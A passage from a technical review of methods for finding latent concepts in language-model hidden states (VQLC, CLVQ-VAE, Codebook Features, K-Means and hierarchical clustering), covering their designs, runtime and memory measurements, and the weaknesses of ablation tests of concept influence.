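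The two versions share the name, the residual encoder, the moving average and the commitment weight of 0.25, but differ in most other parts:

| Part | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting codes | K-Means centres | Farthest-first points |
| Distance to a code | Cosine | Straight-line |
| Assignment in training | Random choice among the five nearest codes | Nearest code |
| Decoder | Four-layer transformer between two linear layers | No transformer |
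| Concept vector | The code | Fresh average of the members |

The random choice was meant to keep more codes in use. Training picked code *j* from the five nearest with a probability proportional to exp(−*D*ⱼ/τ), where *D*ⱼ is the distance to the code and the temperature τ controls the randomness. Yu and colleagues set τ to 1, which is very high for cosine distances. If the five nearest codes are at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, training picks the nearest 22% of the time and the fifth 18%, so the choice is almost uniform. The offset that hidden states share makes cosine distances smaller and the choice even more uniform. Each code therefore moved towards many points that were closer to another code, which probably blurred the boundaries between concepts.

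The transformer decoder also weakened the link between a code and its token. It could use attention to rebuild a token's vector partly from the codes of neighbouring tokens, so each code needed to carry less information about its own token. A decoder without attention rebuilds each vector from that token's code alone.

The first version's ablations, again on AG News with RoBERTa, seem to favour its chosen settings. Sampling among the five nearest codes gave an accuracy drop of 67.9%, compared with 39.6% without sampling, 40.6% with three codes and 44.4% with ten. A temperature of 0.7 gave only 4.8%. For the commitment weight, the drops were:

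| Commitment weight | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 67.9% |
| 0.35 | 58.7% |
| 0.45 | 65.3% |
| 0.55 | 44.2% |

These results vary too erratically to show how the settings affect the score. There is no obvious reason why a weight of 0.45 did better than 0.35, why twenty codes (53.7%) did better than ten, or why increasing the codebook from 400 to 500 codes cut the drop to 7.0%. The score probably varies a lot between runs, and the chosen setting happened to have a good run.

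Another ablation supports this reading. It tests the linear layers around the decoder's transformer and includes results for the standard design on all three datasets and four models. Many of these results differ from the main ones for the same design, by as much as 9.5 points for Llama on movie reviews (8.2% against 17.8%). The main results are the best of three random seeds, which may account for the difference. The linear layers helped in 9 of 12 cases. For BERT on AG News, the drop was 45.8% with the layers and 1.3% without them, a much larger gap than the differences between the two sets of results.

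The revised version removed the K-Means start, the sampling and the transformer, so these ablations are weak evidence about the current method, but they show how sensitive a learned codebook can be. K-Means has fewer settings, and one can compare its runs by total spread without using the final test.

### Predicting a higher layer from a lower one

Garg and colleagues' codebook method, CLVQ-VAE (cross-layer VQ-VAE), predicts a higher layer's hidden states from those of a lower layer. It predicts layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa, layer 32 from layer 28 in Llama, and layer 36 from layer 32 in Qwen. The codes should therefore favour information that the model carries forward or uses between the two layers.

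The design is close to the first version of VQLC, with 400 codes, a residual encoder, sampling among the five nearest codes and moving-average updates. It uses squared Euclidean distance, a decay of 0.99 and a commitment weight of 0.1. The decoder is a six-layer transformer that uses cross-attention to access the unquantized encoder outputs as well as the codes.

This gives the decoder a way around the codebook. It can take the details it needs from the unquantized vectors, so a low reconstruction loss doesn't prove that the codes contain much. Garg and colleagues tested the design by removing the cross-attention in nine combinations of model and dataset. A lower accuracy after the removal of a concept's direction means a more influential concept:

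| Model and data | Accuracy after removal, full model | Accuracy after removal, codes only |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, movie reviews | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 0.613 | 0.515 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 0.099 | 0.107 |
| BERT, movie reviews | 0.531 | 0.756 |
| BERT, toxicity | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.649 | 0.744 |
| Qwen, movie reviews | 0.611 | 0.725 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.581 | 0.593 |
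| Qwen, AG News | 0.754 | 0.803 |

The full model did better in seven of the nine cases, and its codes were less similar to one another in eight. Garg and colleagues conclude that information from the lower layer helps the codebook learn distinct concepts. The result suggests that better reconstruction and more useful concepts are separate goals, and it is surprising because one would expect codes to become more informative when the decoder has nothing else to use.

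Tests of the encoder support the same conclusion. On movie reviews with RoBERTa, a fixed α of 0 gave a perplexity of 237 and a validation loss (measured on text held out from training) of 0.045. Learning α with an upper limit of 0.5 lowered the loss to 0.033 but also lowered the perplexity to 211. Raising the limit to 1 gave the same loss but a perplexity of only 63, so the encoder used far fewer codes without rebuilding the higher layer any better. In the first version of VQLC, by contrast, the learned encoder increased perplexity. Whether re-encoding spreads tokens over more codes seems to depend on the rest of the design.

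A high commitment weight also concentrated tokens on fewer codes. On the same data, perplexity was 213 with a weight of 0, 210 with 0.1, 171 with 0.6 and 24 with 1. Van den Oord and colleagues found their results stable for weights from 0.1 to 2, but warned that the right value depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss. A weight that worked for images may therefore not work for hidden states.

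Sampling hardly mattered in CLVQ-VAE. Accuracy fell from 0.760 before removal to between 0.078 and 0.091 after it, whether training always chose the nearest code, sampled among all 400, or used a setting in between. The distance measure may explain the contrast with VQLC. Squared straight-line distances can differ by much more than cosine distances, in which case a temperature of 1 adds little randomness. For example, with squared distances of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, training would pick the nearest code 86% of the time.

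The comparison of starting points covered random tokens from the data and the two K-Means variants. Random tokens gave the most influential concepts in only 2 of 12 settings, and language models acting as judges preferred them in 25% of pairwise comparisons. One of the two settings was AG News with Qwen, where accuracy after removal was 0.653 with the random start and 0.754 with ordinary K-Means. The revised VQLC also did better with a random start there, though it used a different layer and test. A structured start may not suit this dataset and model, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

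### Training a model to use codes

VQLC and CLVQ-VAE analyse a frozen model, which does not use the codes in its own computation. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks into the model itself and fine-tuned it to use them. Each codebook sits after an attention head or a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It replaces that component's output with the sum of the *k* codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it.

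The fine-tuning combines the model's usual next-token loss with a reconstruction loss for the codes, and uses the straight-through gradient. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only the codes for reconstruction, but the model performed significantly worse. Codes that approximate a frozen model's vectors evidently lose information the model needs. This doesn't damage a model that VQLC analyses, but it is a reminder that a concept accounts for only part of a hidden state.

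Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss in performance, though not all of it. The models were a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million, trained on Wikipedia articles. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly:

| Codebooks | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| After attention heads, *k* = 8 | 57.9% | 46.7% |
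| After attention heads, *k* = 64 | – | 48.4% |
| After feedforward blocks, *k* = 100 | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| After feedforward blocks, 16 groups with *k* = 64 | – | 48.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues call the loss modest. For the larger model with *k* = 8, it was about the same as the loss from switching to a much smaller ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which reached 46.8%. The better results also needed many codes per vector. With *k* = 64, each vector belongs to 64 codes, so these codebooks do not divide tokens into separate groups as VQLC does.

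To test more clearly what the codes represent, Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue sequences generated by a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to 10 others. Some codes responded to one particular state, and identified it with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in several feedforward layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those suited to the new state.

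The model in this analysis used one code at a time after both attention heads and feedforward blocks. Only 63.7% of its moves between states were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original model. Using 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 95.8%, but the codes would then be harder to interpret because a state would no longer correspond to a single code.

In the language models, codes could also control the topic of generated text. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a text, then read examples and kept the codes that seemed to represent a topic. They activated these codes at every token. When they replaced all the active codes in the selected attention heads of the Wikipedia model, the share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the share mentioning video games rose from 2.5% to 75%. In the story model, replacing one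 active code in each selected codebook raised the share of texts mentioning fire from 2.5% to 100% and the share mentioning dragons from 2.5% to 65%. The published version, *Codebook Features* (2024), also reports control over the gender of pronouns.

A simple word-based classifier counted the topics, so these figures measure whether the subject came up, but not whether the text stayed on it or read well. Still, the intervention changed what the model wrote, which is stronger evidence of an effect than similarity among the tokens that share a code. The intervention also revealed a problem with naming codes from their tokens. In the story model, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. The model may store information about a phrase at a neighbouring token and retrieve it later through attention.

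## Runtime and memory measured

Two studies measured the time and memory these methods use. In both, standard hierarchical clustering reached the limits of a large server at a few hundred thousand tokens, while K-Means handled far more. The evidence that a codebook scales better than K-Means is much weaker, because the difference in their memory use comes mainly from how the K-Means program handled its data.

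### Measurements on Qwen

For the revised VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues ran all three methods on hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B, which have 2,048 numbers each. They set *K* to 400 and increased the dataset from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. Their hardware included an NVIDIA H100 GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once and has its own memory.

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 1.94 GB at 10,000 tokens, 2.54 GB at 500,000 | About 1 to 9 minutes |
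| K-Means | 1.81 GB at 10,000 tokens, 17.52 GB at 500,000 | About 1 to 7 minutes |
| Hierarchical clustering | 229 GB at 200,000 tokens, failure on larger datasets | 3.5 hours at 100,000 tokens |

The memory column mixes two kinds of memory. VQLC trains on the GPU, while hierarchical clustering runs on the CPU and uses main memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful. VQLC's figure also leaves out most of the data, which must have stayed in main memory or on disk while the program read one batch at a time. At 4 bytes per number, 500,000 hidden states take 4.1 GB, more than the 2.54 GB that VQLC used in total.

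The K-Means program evidently kept the whole dataset in memory instead of working in batches. Between the smallest and the largest dataset, its memory use grew by about 32,000 bytes per token. One hidden state takes 8,192 bytes, so the program seems to have held the equivalent of four copies of the dataset, or two copies if it stored each number in 8 bytes. K-Means only needs a running sum and a count to update each centre, so a program can read the hidden states in batches and still get the same result. Mini-batch K-Means would also save memory, but its results would differ slightly.

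NVIDIA's *K-Means*, a guide to its clustering software, gives a formula for the memory needed. The formula adds up the memory for the data, the centres and a small block of distances, and reserves 20% of the available memory for temporary use. For 500,000 of these hidden states and 400 centres, it gives 5.2 GB, less than a third of the 17.52 GB in the table. Sending 50,000 hidden states to the GPU at a time would reduce the estimate to 0.6 GB. The smallest K-Means run in the table suggests a fixed overhead of about 1.5 GB, so the total would be around 2 GB, slightly less than VQLC used.

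VQLC was also a little slower than K-Means, taking 9 minutes on the largest dataset compared with 7. Both were much faster than hierarchical clustering, which took more than 20 times as long as VQLC to cluster a fifth as many tokens.

The first version of the paper reported different memory figures, about 300 GB for hierarchical clustering at 200,000 tokens and about 50 GB for VQLC at 300,000. The revised VQLC drops the transformer decoder and K-Means initialization, which should save some memory. But the hidden states of 300,000 tokens take only 2.5 GB, so 50 GB is hard to explain by the design alone. The first version recorded both CPU and GPU memory, so its figure may include main memory that the revised figure leaves out.

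### Measurements on BERT

The other measurements come from the comparison by Hawasly and colleagues on fine-tuned BERT models, with 600 clusters and a memory limit of 500 GB. The figures for the part-of-speech data, averaged over the top three layers, were:

| Method | Tokens | Peak memory | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 245,000 | 450.4 GB | 13.8 hours |
| Leaders, then hierarchical clustering | 906,000 | 421.4 GB | 14.2 hours |
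| K-Means | 906,000 | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-Means processed 3.7 times as many tokens as hierarchical clustering in about two thirds of the time and with 3% of the memory. The time for Leaders excludes the extra passes over the data needed to find a threshold that would condense it enough.

The times are CPU time, which is summed over all processor cores, so eight cores busy for an hour count as eight hours. Scikit-learn's K-Means can spread its work over several cores, so a user might have waited far less than nine hours. SciPy's routine merges one pair at a time on a single core, so the wait for hierarchical clustering was probably close to the full 13.8 hours. The K-Means figure also covers ten random starts, at about 54 minutes each.

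The memory figure for hierarchical clustering is consistent with SciPy's source code. In Debian's archived copy of *_hierarchy.pyx*, the routine for Ward's method copies the entire distance array before the first merge. For 245,000 tokens, the two arrays take 480 billion bytes. Memory tools often count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which gives 447 GB, within 1% of the measured value. For 200,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 298 GB, in line with the first VQLC paper. The revised paper's 229 GB corresponds to about one and a half arrays, so the run probably used different software or the peak was measured differently.

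Holding two copies of the distances also explains why both studies failed at about the same point, since two copies fill 500 GB at roughly 250,000 tokens. Müllner's option to overwrite the original distances would raise this limit to about 350,000 tokens, because halving the memory per pair allows only 1.4 times as many tokens.

The study's other two datasets are less reliable as evidence because their token counts differ between the quality results and the runtime and memory results. The quality results list 923,000 tokens for the full syntactic-category dataset and 797,000 for the full semantic-tag dataset, while the runtime and memory results swap the two counts. The quality results are probably right, because with their counts K-Means' memory rises with the number of tokens, from 13.0 GB for 797,000 to 13.6 GB for 906,000 and 16.2 GB for 923,000, and its CPU time rises in the same order.

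### How much depends on the software

One round of K-Means needs almost the same number of multiplications in the two studies (tokens × centres × coordinates):

- BERT: 906,000 × 600 × 768, or about 420 billion.
- Qwen: 500,000 × 400 × 2,048, or about 410 billion.

Yet one study reports nine hours and the other seven minutes. The ten starts and the use of CPU time explain much of the difference, and the hardware and number of rounds probably explain the rest. The two times therefore can't be used to estimate how K-Means slows down as the data grow.

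Better software can make K-Means much faster still. Yang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-KMeans*, found that ordinary GPU programs spend most of the assignment step moving data. These programs write a table of the distances from every point to every centre to memory, then read it back to find each point's nearest centre. In one test the arithmetic took 2.6 milliseconds, while writing and reading the table took about 23. Flash-KMeans makes two changes, neither of which affects the mathematics of K-Means. It keeps only the nearest centre found so far for each point, so it never stores the table. It also sorts the points by cluster before adding them up, which prevents many parts of the GPU from updating the same centre at once.

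On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, this program assigned a million points with 128 coordinates to 8,192 centres in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 122.5 milliseconds for a standard program. This assignment takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as one round in either concept study. Qwen's hidden states would take longer to read because they have more coordinates, but even a few hundred rounds should take only seconds. In the tests, the program was up to 17.9 times as fast as the best alternative and more than 200 times as fast as Faiss, a widely used library for searching and clustering vectors.

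VQLC's extra two minutes on Qwen are therefore not a reliable measure of the difference in speed between the methods. A more efficient VQLC program might also be faster, but it would still have to train an encoder and a decoder as well as compare hidden states with codes.

### An estimate for 5 million tokens

Suppose a reader has 5 million tokens of text and one GPU, and wants 400 concepts from the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B without discarding any tokens. Extrapolating from the measurements gives the following rough costs:

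| Step | Memory or storage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the hidden states | 41 GB of storage | 5 minutes to 1 hour |
| K-Means, in batches | 5 GB on the GPU, 41 GB in main memory | 5 minutes to 1 hour |
| VQLC | 8 GB on the GPU, 41 GB in main memory or on disk | About 80 minutes |
| Hierarchical clustering, stored distances | 200,000 GB | About a year |
| Hierarchical clustering, memory-saving routine | 82 GB | A year or more |

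**Extraction.** A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 3 billion parameters and 5 million tokens, that is 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or five minutes on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion per second. Real runs are slower. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about five hours on one A100 GPU for 24 million tokens, using transcoders (relatives of sparse autoencoders) for Google's Gemma models. At that rate, 5 million tokens would take about an hour. Saving a single layer may take less time, because that run also computed and saved the transcoders' features.

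Extraction is this fast only because the text already exists. Recording hidden states while a model writes new text can take far longer, since the model produces one token at a time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving the hidden states slowed generation substantially, and all the experiments together took several weeks to months.

**Storage.** Each hidden state takes 8,192 bytes, so 5 million take 41 GB for one layer and about 1.5 TB for all 36. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve both figures. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training transcoders that span several layers, says such work usually requires several terabytes. Its software reduces this by up to 3.6 times by rounding each number to one byte and compressing the result. For one layer, the space saved is hardly worth the risk that rounding erases small differences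 that separate concepts. This could happen if a few coordinates are much larger than the others, because the software uses one scale factor per layer.

**K-Means.** The program behind the Qwen measurements would need about 160 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU. NVIDIA's formula gives about 51 GB for holding one copy of the data on the GPU, and about 5 GB for sending 500,000 hidden states at a time. A second buffer, which lets the GPU load one batch while it works on another, raises the 5 GB to about 10 GB. NVIDIA's *Kmeans*, the reference page for the Python version, warns that speed drops rapidly unless the data are in pinned memory (main memory that the operating system cannot move to disk). The computer should therefore have well over 41 GB of main memory.

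If the time grows linearly from the Qwen measurements, one start takes about an hour, but the Flash-KMeans tests suggest a much lower figure. Flash-KMeans completed a round on a billion points with 128 coordinates each in 41.4 seconds, although most of the data did not fit on the GPU. The reader's dataset contains about a twelfth as many numbers and needs about a thousandth of the arithmetic, so at the same numerical precision a round should take at most 3.3 seconds, or about five and a half minutes for 100 rounds.

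Some software trains on only a sample by default, which would defeat the purpose of using all the text. Faiss takes a sample when there are more than 256 training points per centre, the default limit listed in *Clustering.h*. With 400 centres, it would train on 102,400 hidden states, about 2% of the 5 million, unless the user raises the limit.

**VQLC.** If memory use and runtime keep growing as measured, going from 500,000 to 5 million tokens would bring them to about 8 GB of GPU memory and 80 minutes. This assumes the same number of training passes over the data, although a larger dataset might need fewer. The farthest-first start adds little computation if the program updates each point's distance to its nearest code as it adds new codes, because it then computes one distance per point and code, as in a single round of K-Means. Repeating the run with three seeds, as Yu and colleagues did,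 would take about four hours, and testing other settings would take longer. All these runs can use the same extracted hidden states.

**Hierarchical clustering.** The dataset has 50 times as many tokens as the run that took 3.5 hours, and therefore 2,500 times as many pairs. If time grows quadratically, clustering the full dataset would take 8,750 hours, or about a year. Two copies of the distances would take 200 TB. Müllner's memory-saving routine needs only about 82 GB for the vectors at 8 bytes per number, but its running time still grows quadratically.

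To get a tree, a reader could instead filter the tokens down to about 210,000, as Dalvi and colleagues did. Clustering that many would take about 15 hours at the speed measured on Qwen. Two copies of the distances would need about 350 GB of memory, while the vectors in the memory-saving routine would need about 3.4 GB.

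## Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept

A method that groups hidden states quickly may still produce groups unrelated to the model's predictions. Researchers check for this by ablation, removing a concept's direction from a hidden state and seeing whether the prediction changes. Both versions of the VQLC paper apply such a test to hierarchical clustering, K-Means and VQLC, but K-Means performed best in the first version and VQLC in the revised one.

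### Removing a direction

The test has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to find the token that contributed most to the prediction.
2. Look up that token's latent concept.
3. Remove the direction of the concept's vector from the task-decision representation.
4. Compare the prediction before and after the removal.

The third step uses orthogonal projection. If *h* is the hidden state and *v* the concept vector, the ablated state is

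$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Here *h* · *v* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The fraction measures how far *h* extends along *v*. The formula subtracts that component, leaving only the part of *h* perpendicular to *v*, unchanged.

If the hidden state is (3, 4) and the concept direction is (1, 0), their dot product is 3, so the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Suppose the model chooses between two labels using a readout with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −5. Before the removal, the readout gives 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻²) converts to a confidence of 0.88. Afterwards it gives 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, or a confidence of 0.27. The confidence change is 0.61, and the prediction also changes because the confidence drops below 0.5.

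The length of the concept vector does not affect this result, so projecting out (2, 0) or (6, 0) would also leave (0, 4). In the LACOAT study, where this kind of test originated, Yu and colleagues subtracted the whole concept vector, which makes the result depend heavily on its length. Subtracting (2, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (1, 4) and a confidence of 0.50, while subtracting (6, 0) leaves (−3, 4) and a confidence of 0.02. When Garg and colleagues used LACOAT as a baseline, they replaced the subtraction with a projection because projection targets the concept more precisely.

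Yu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on three tasks. As a control, they also subtracted random vectors of the same length as the concept vector:

| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, concept subtracted | Accuracy, random vector subtracted | Predictions changed by concept | Predictions changed by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
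| Inference | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Both kinds of vector move the hidden state equally far, so the difference must come from their direction. But on sentiment and toxicity, accuracy falls to roughly chance for two labels, possibly because the most influential token in the last layer is usually the classification token. Its concept vector is then an average of very similar states, so subtracting it may cancel most of the state, including much that is unrelated to the concept.

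### The revised results

The revised VQLC paper measures confidence change in 12 settings, which combine three datasets (AG News, movie reviews and toxic comments) with four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B). Averaging the scores over the settings gives a different order from counting first places:

| | VQLC | Hierarchical clustering | K-Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with the highest score | 7 | 0 | 5 |
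| Mean confidence change | 0.339 | 0.333 | 0.308 |

Hierarchical clustering never comes first, yet its mean is only 0.006 below VQLC's and well above that of K-Means, which comes first five times.

Roughly two thirds of VQLC's average lead over K-Means comes from one setting, AG News with BERT, where K-Means scores 0.504 and VQLC about 0.749. Over the other 11 settings, VQLC leads by only about 0.012 on average, and K-Means wins five. Yu and colleagues describe VQLC's gains as clearest on decoder-only models, but most of its average lead over K-Means comes from BERT, which is an encoder.

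The 7–5 split is weak evidence by itself that either method is better. If VQLC and K-Means had equal chances of winning each setting, a split at least this uneven would occur 77% of the time. The gaps between methods are also small compared with the effect of choices within VQLC. On AG News with RoBERTa, the best and worst methods differ by only 0.008, less than the effect of doubling the number of codes. On AG News with Qwen, choosing different starting codes changed the score by as much as VQLC's average lead over K-Means across all 12 settings.

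The AG News scores for the two encoders may also be close together because the ablation removes nearly everything the classifier needs. Fine-tuned classifiers are usually almost certain of their predictions. If an ablation erased all information about the topic, such a classifier might give each of the four topics a probability of about 25%, for a confidence change of about 0.75. It might instead give every text the same label. If the topics are equally common, its confidence in its original prediction would then stay about the same for a quarter of the texts and fall to nearly zero for the rest, which again averages to a change of about 0.75. VQLC scores almost exactly 0.75 with BERT, and all three methods score about 0.72 with RoBERTa. Scores this close to 0.75 can't show which method found the most specific concept.

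The share of predictions that changed is consistent with this. In the codebook-size test on AG News with RoBERTa, it was between 79% and 88%. Guessing at random among the four topics would change 75%, so the ablation goes slightly beyond erasing the topic and tends to push the model away from its original answer. The share also varied more than the confidence change did, as expected if the ablation leaves the topics nearly tied, because a small shift can then change which topic the model predicts.

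### The first version's results

The first version of the paper used the same datasets and four model families but a different measure. Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the hidden states and measured how much its accuracy fell after the ablation. K-Means caused the largest drop in 7 of the 12 settings, including 5 of the 6 with decoder-only models. The revised version reports VQLC's clearest gains on these same decoder-only models.

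Chance explains the decoder-only result less well than it explains the overall count. If the three methods were equally likely to win each setting, any one of the three would win at least 7 of the 12 settings about 20% of the time, but at least 5 of the 6 decoder-only settings only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the settings are independent, but they are not, because several share a model or a dataset.

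The design of VQLC changed between the versions, and the measure changed from a probe's accuracy to the model's confidence.

The change of measure could reverse a ranking even if the concepts stayed the same. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision boundary. If confidence in the right label falls from 0.99 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same although confidence has changed by 0.44. If a wrong prediction becomes right, accuracy rises. A probe may also use information that the model does not use. This is more likely in a decoder-only model, which produces its answer as a word from its vocabulary, than in a fine-tuned encoder, whose own classifier does much the same job as the probe. K-Means might therefore have removed directions that the probes for Llama and Qwen used but the models themselves did not.

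The redesign of VQLC is an equally plausible cause, since the first version's scores varied widely with small changes in its settings. Separating the two causes would require scoring both versions of VQLC with both measures. The published results cover only the old version with the old measure and the new version with the new measure.

### The offset in every concept vector

Both measures have a more basic problem, because projecting out a plain average of hidden states removes the layer's shared offset along with whatever is specific to the concept. The prediction may then change because the concept was removed, or because the resulting state is unlike any the model normally produces.

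A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every hidden state has 10 as its first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1 for sports news and −1 for other news, and the two are equally common, so the overall mean is (10, 0). The readout has weights (1, 2) and a bias of −10. For a sports text it gives 10 + 2 − 10 = 2, a confidence of 0.88 that the text is about sports. The first coordinate contains no information about the topic, but the bias only works if that coordinate is 10. The sports concept has the vector (10, 1). Removing different directions from a sports text has these effects:

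| Direction removed | State afterwards | Confidence in "sports" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | 0.88 |
| Concept vector (10, 1) | (0, 0) | Below 0.001 |
| Overall mean (10, 0) | (0, 1) | Below 0.001 |
| Concept vector minus overall mean (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 0.50 |

Removing the overall mean harms the prediction about as much as removing the concept, even though it leaves the topic information intact. Only the last row isolates the concept, because there the state keeps its offset but loses the topic. Confidence in that row falls to about 50%.

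The example also shows that an incoherent cluster can get a high score. A cluster with equal numbers of sports and other texts would have the average (10, 0), the same as the overall mean, and removing its direction would reduce the confidence almost to zero. The more mixed a cluster is, the closer its average tends to be to the overall mean, so the test may not give low scores to the least informative clusters.

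Yu and colleagues raise a related concern in the first version, where they try to explain why K-Means did so well. They suggest that removing the direction of a centre in a dense region can greatly disturb a hidden state, even if the centre doesn't correspond to a meaningful concept. This is partly why they turn to other kinds of evaluation. The concern also applies to hierarchical clustering and the revised VQLC, because they use plain averages too. The codes in the first version would also contain the offset, because the encoder keeps much of the original hidden state.

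How much this matters depends on the model. If the readout gave the first coordinate no weight, removing the offset would change nothing. In GPT-2's last layer, the direction of the overall mean accounts for roughly 90% of the squared length of a typical word's average hidden state, so projecting it out would remove most of the vector. The share may well differ in the four models of the VQLC study.

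### Controls for the offset

The first version of the VQLC paper compares the original states only with the ablated ones, so its accuracy drops don't show how much removing another direction would have lowered accuracy. Confidence change also compares a state with its ablated copy, so it has the same limitation without a control.

The most common control is a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used one to test a direction associated with "derailed" responses. Removing that direction at every layer reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 responses in the two halves, but still left 19 and 23 derailed.

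For a concept vector that contains the offset, however, a random direction is too weak a control. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/*d* of a hidden state's squared length, which is 0.13% for BERT's 768 dimensions. A concept vector whose cosine similarity to the hidden state is 0.9 accounts for 81% (0.9²), over 600 times as much. Projecting out the concept vector therefore removes far more of the hidden state than projecting out a random direction, whatever the concept means. LACOAT's subtraction avoids this problem because its random vectors are as long as the concept vectors, but those random vectors don't contain the offset either.

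In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tested 17 concepts, such as sentiment and negation, in 29 models. He measured how far apart the final layer keeps sentences that express a concept and sentences that don't. Removing the concept's direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. It reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions did in each of the 472 combinations of model and concept he included. He had left out 21 others, mostly from GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation. Henry warns against treating the ratio of the two percentages as a measure of strength, because it grows with the model's width, *d*. The effect of removing a random direction shrinks at about the rate of 1/*d*.

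Henry's directions avoid the offset problem in another way. Each is the average hidden state of sentences that express the concept minus the average of those that don't. If the two averages are μ + *a* and μ + *b*, where μ is the offset, the difference is *a* − *b* and the offset cancels. His method needs sentences labelled in advance, which clustering is meant to avoid, but a researcher can get a similar effect by subtracting the overall mean from each concept vector:

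$$u_k = \frac{v_k - \mu}{\lVert v_k - \mu \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot u_k\big)\,u_k$$

The second formula sets the hidden state's position along the concept's direction to the average instead of zero, so the ablated state stays closer to those the model normally produces. The last row of the sports example uses this formula.

A researcher who wants to keep the original concept vectors can project out the overall mean as a control. If this changes the model's confidence by 0.70 and projecting out the concept vector changes it by 0.72, the score provides little evidence about the concept. If projecting out the mean changes it by only 0.05, the offset probably doesn't explain the concept vector's effect. The control requires one extra vector per layer and no new clustering.

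A stricter control than a random direction is a direction learned by the same procedure from meaningless data, such as shuffled labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used both controls to test a direction learned from energy labels. That direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in the hidden states, more than any of 500 random directions, which averaged under 0.3%. Removing it made the probe's performance collapse, whereas removing a direction learned from shuffled labels left performance largely unchanged.

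For clustering, the equivalent of shuffled labels is a random group of tokens of the same size as the concept. The average of several hundred random tokens will be close to the overall mean, so for a large concept this control is nearly the same as projecting out the mean. An average of five tokens is noisier than an average of 500, so for a small concept the control also shows how much effect that noise can have.

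In addition to a random direction, Garg and colleagues used a third kind of control for their codebook, removing the direction of a code that the method had assigned to other tokens. Such a code should contain roughly the same offset as the assigned code, so any difference between their effects is more likely to reflect the concepts. Removing the assigned code's direction did more damage in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, which is evidence that the offset doesn't explain the whole effect. But they chose the other codes with a probability proportional to their distance from the assigned code, which favours very different concepts. A nearby code would be a harder test, because it would show whether the model depends on this concept or only on something that nearby concepts share.

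### Labels, assignments and redundancy

Even with the offset under control, the test may measure dependence on the label rather than on the concept. In the LACOAT study, Yu and colleagues counted the last-layer concepts that drew at least 90% of their members from sentences of one sentiment. These made up 95% of the concepts in RoBERTa, 94% in XLM-RoBERTa, 78% in BERT and 67% in Llama-2-7B-chat. The average of such a concept's members is likely to point partly towards "positive" or "negative" in general. Removing it could therefore reverse a prediction whether the members are complaints about acting or about plot, and the score would not show which of these the prediction depended on.

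Coarse and fine concepts can therefore score alike. If a model classifies a report on a relay race as sports news, removing a swimming concept could have the same effect as removing a general sports concept, because both contain the direction that separates sports from other news. To test whether the prediction depends on swimming in particular, one would first have to remove the average direction of all sports texts and then check whether removing the swimming concept still has an effect. In a classifier with only four topics it may have none, because distinguishing swimming from athletics doesn't help to choose between the topics.

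The test also depends on assigning the token to the right concept. Yu and colleagues measured how often LACOAT's classifier assigned held-out tokens to the cluster they came from. In BERT's last layer, it was right for 84% of tokens in part-of-speech tagging and 68% in sentiment classification; for sentiment in Llama-2-7B-chat, it was right for 66%. The right concept was among the top five candidates at least 94% of the time, so most errors involve similar concepts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how close together concepts lie in the last layer. A low ablation score may therefore come from a wrong assignment rather than a poor concept. This might explain K-Means' unusually low score on AG News with BERT, because the revised baseline forms its clusters with one distance measure and assigns new tokens with another.

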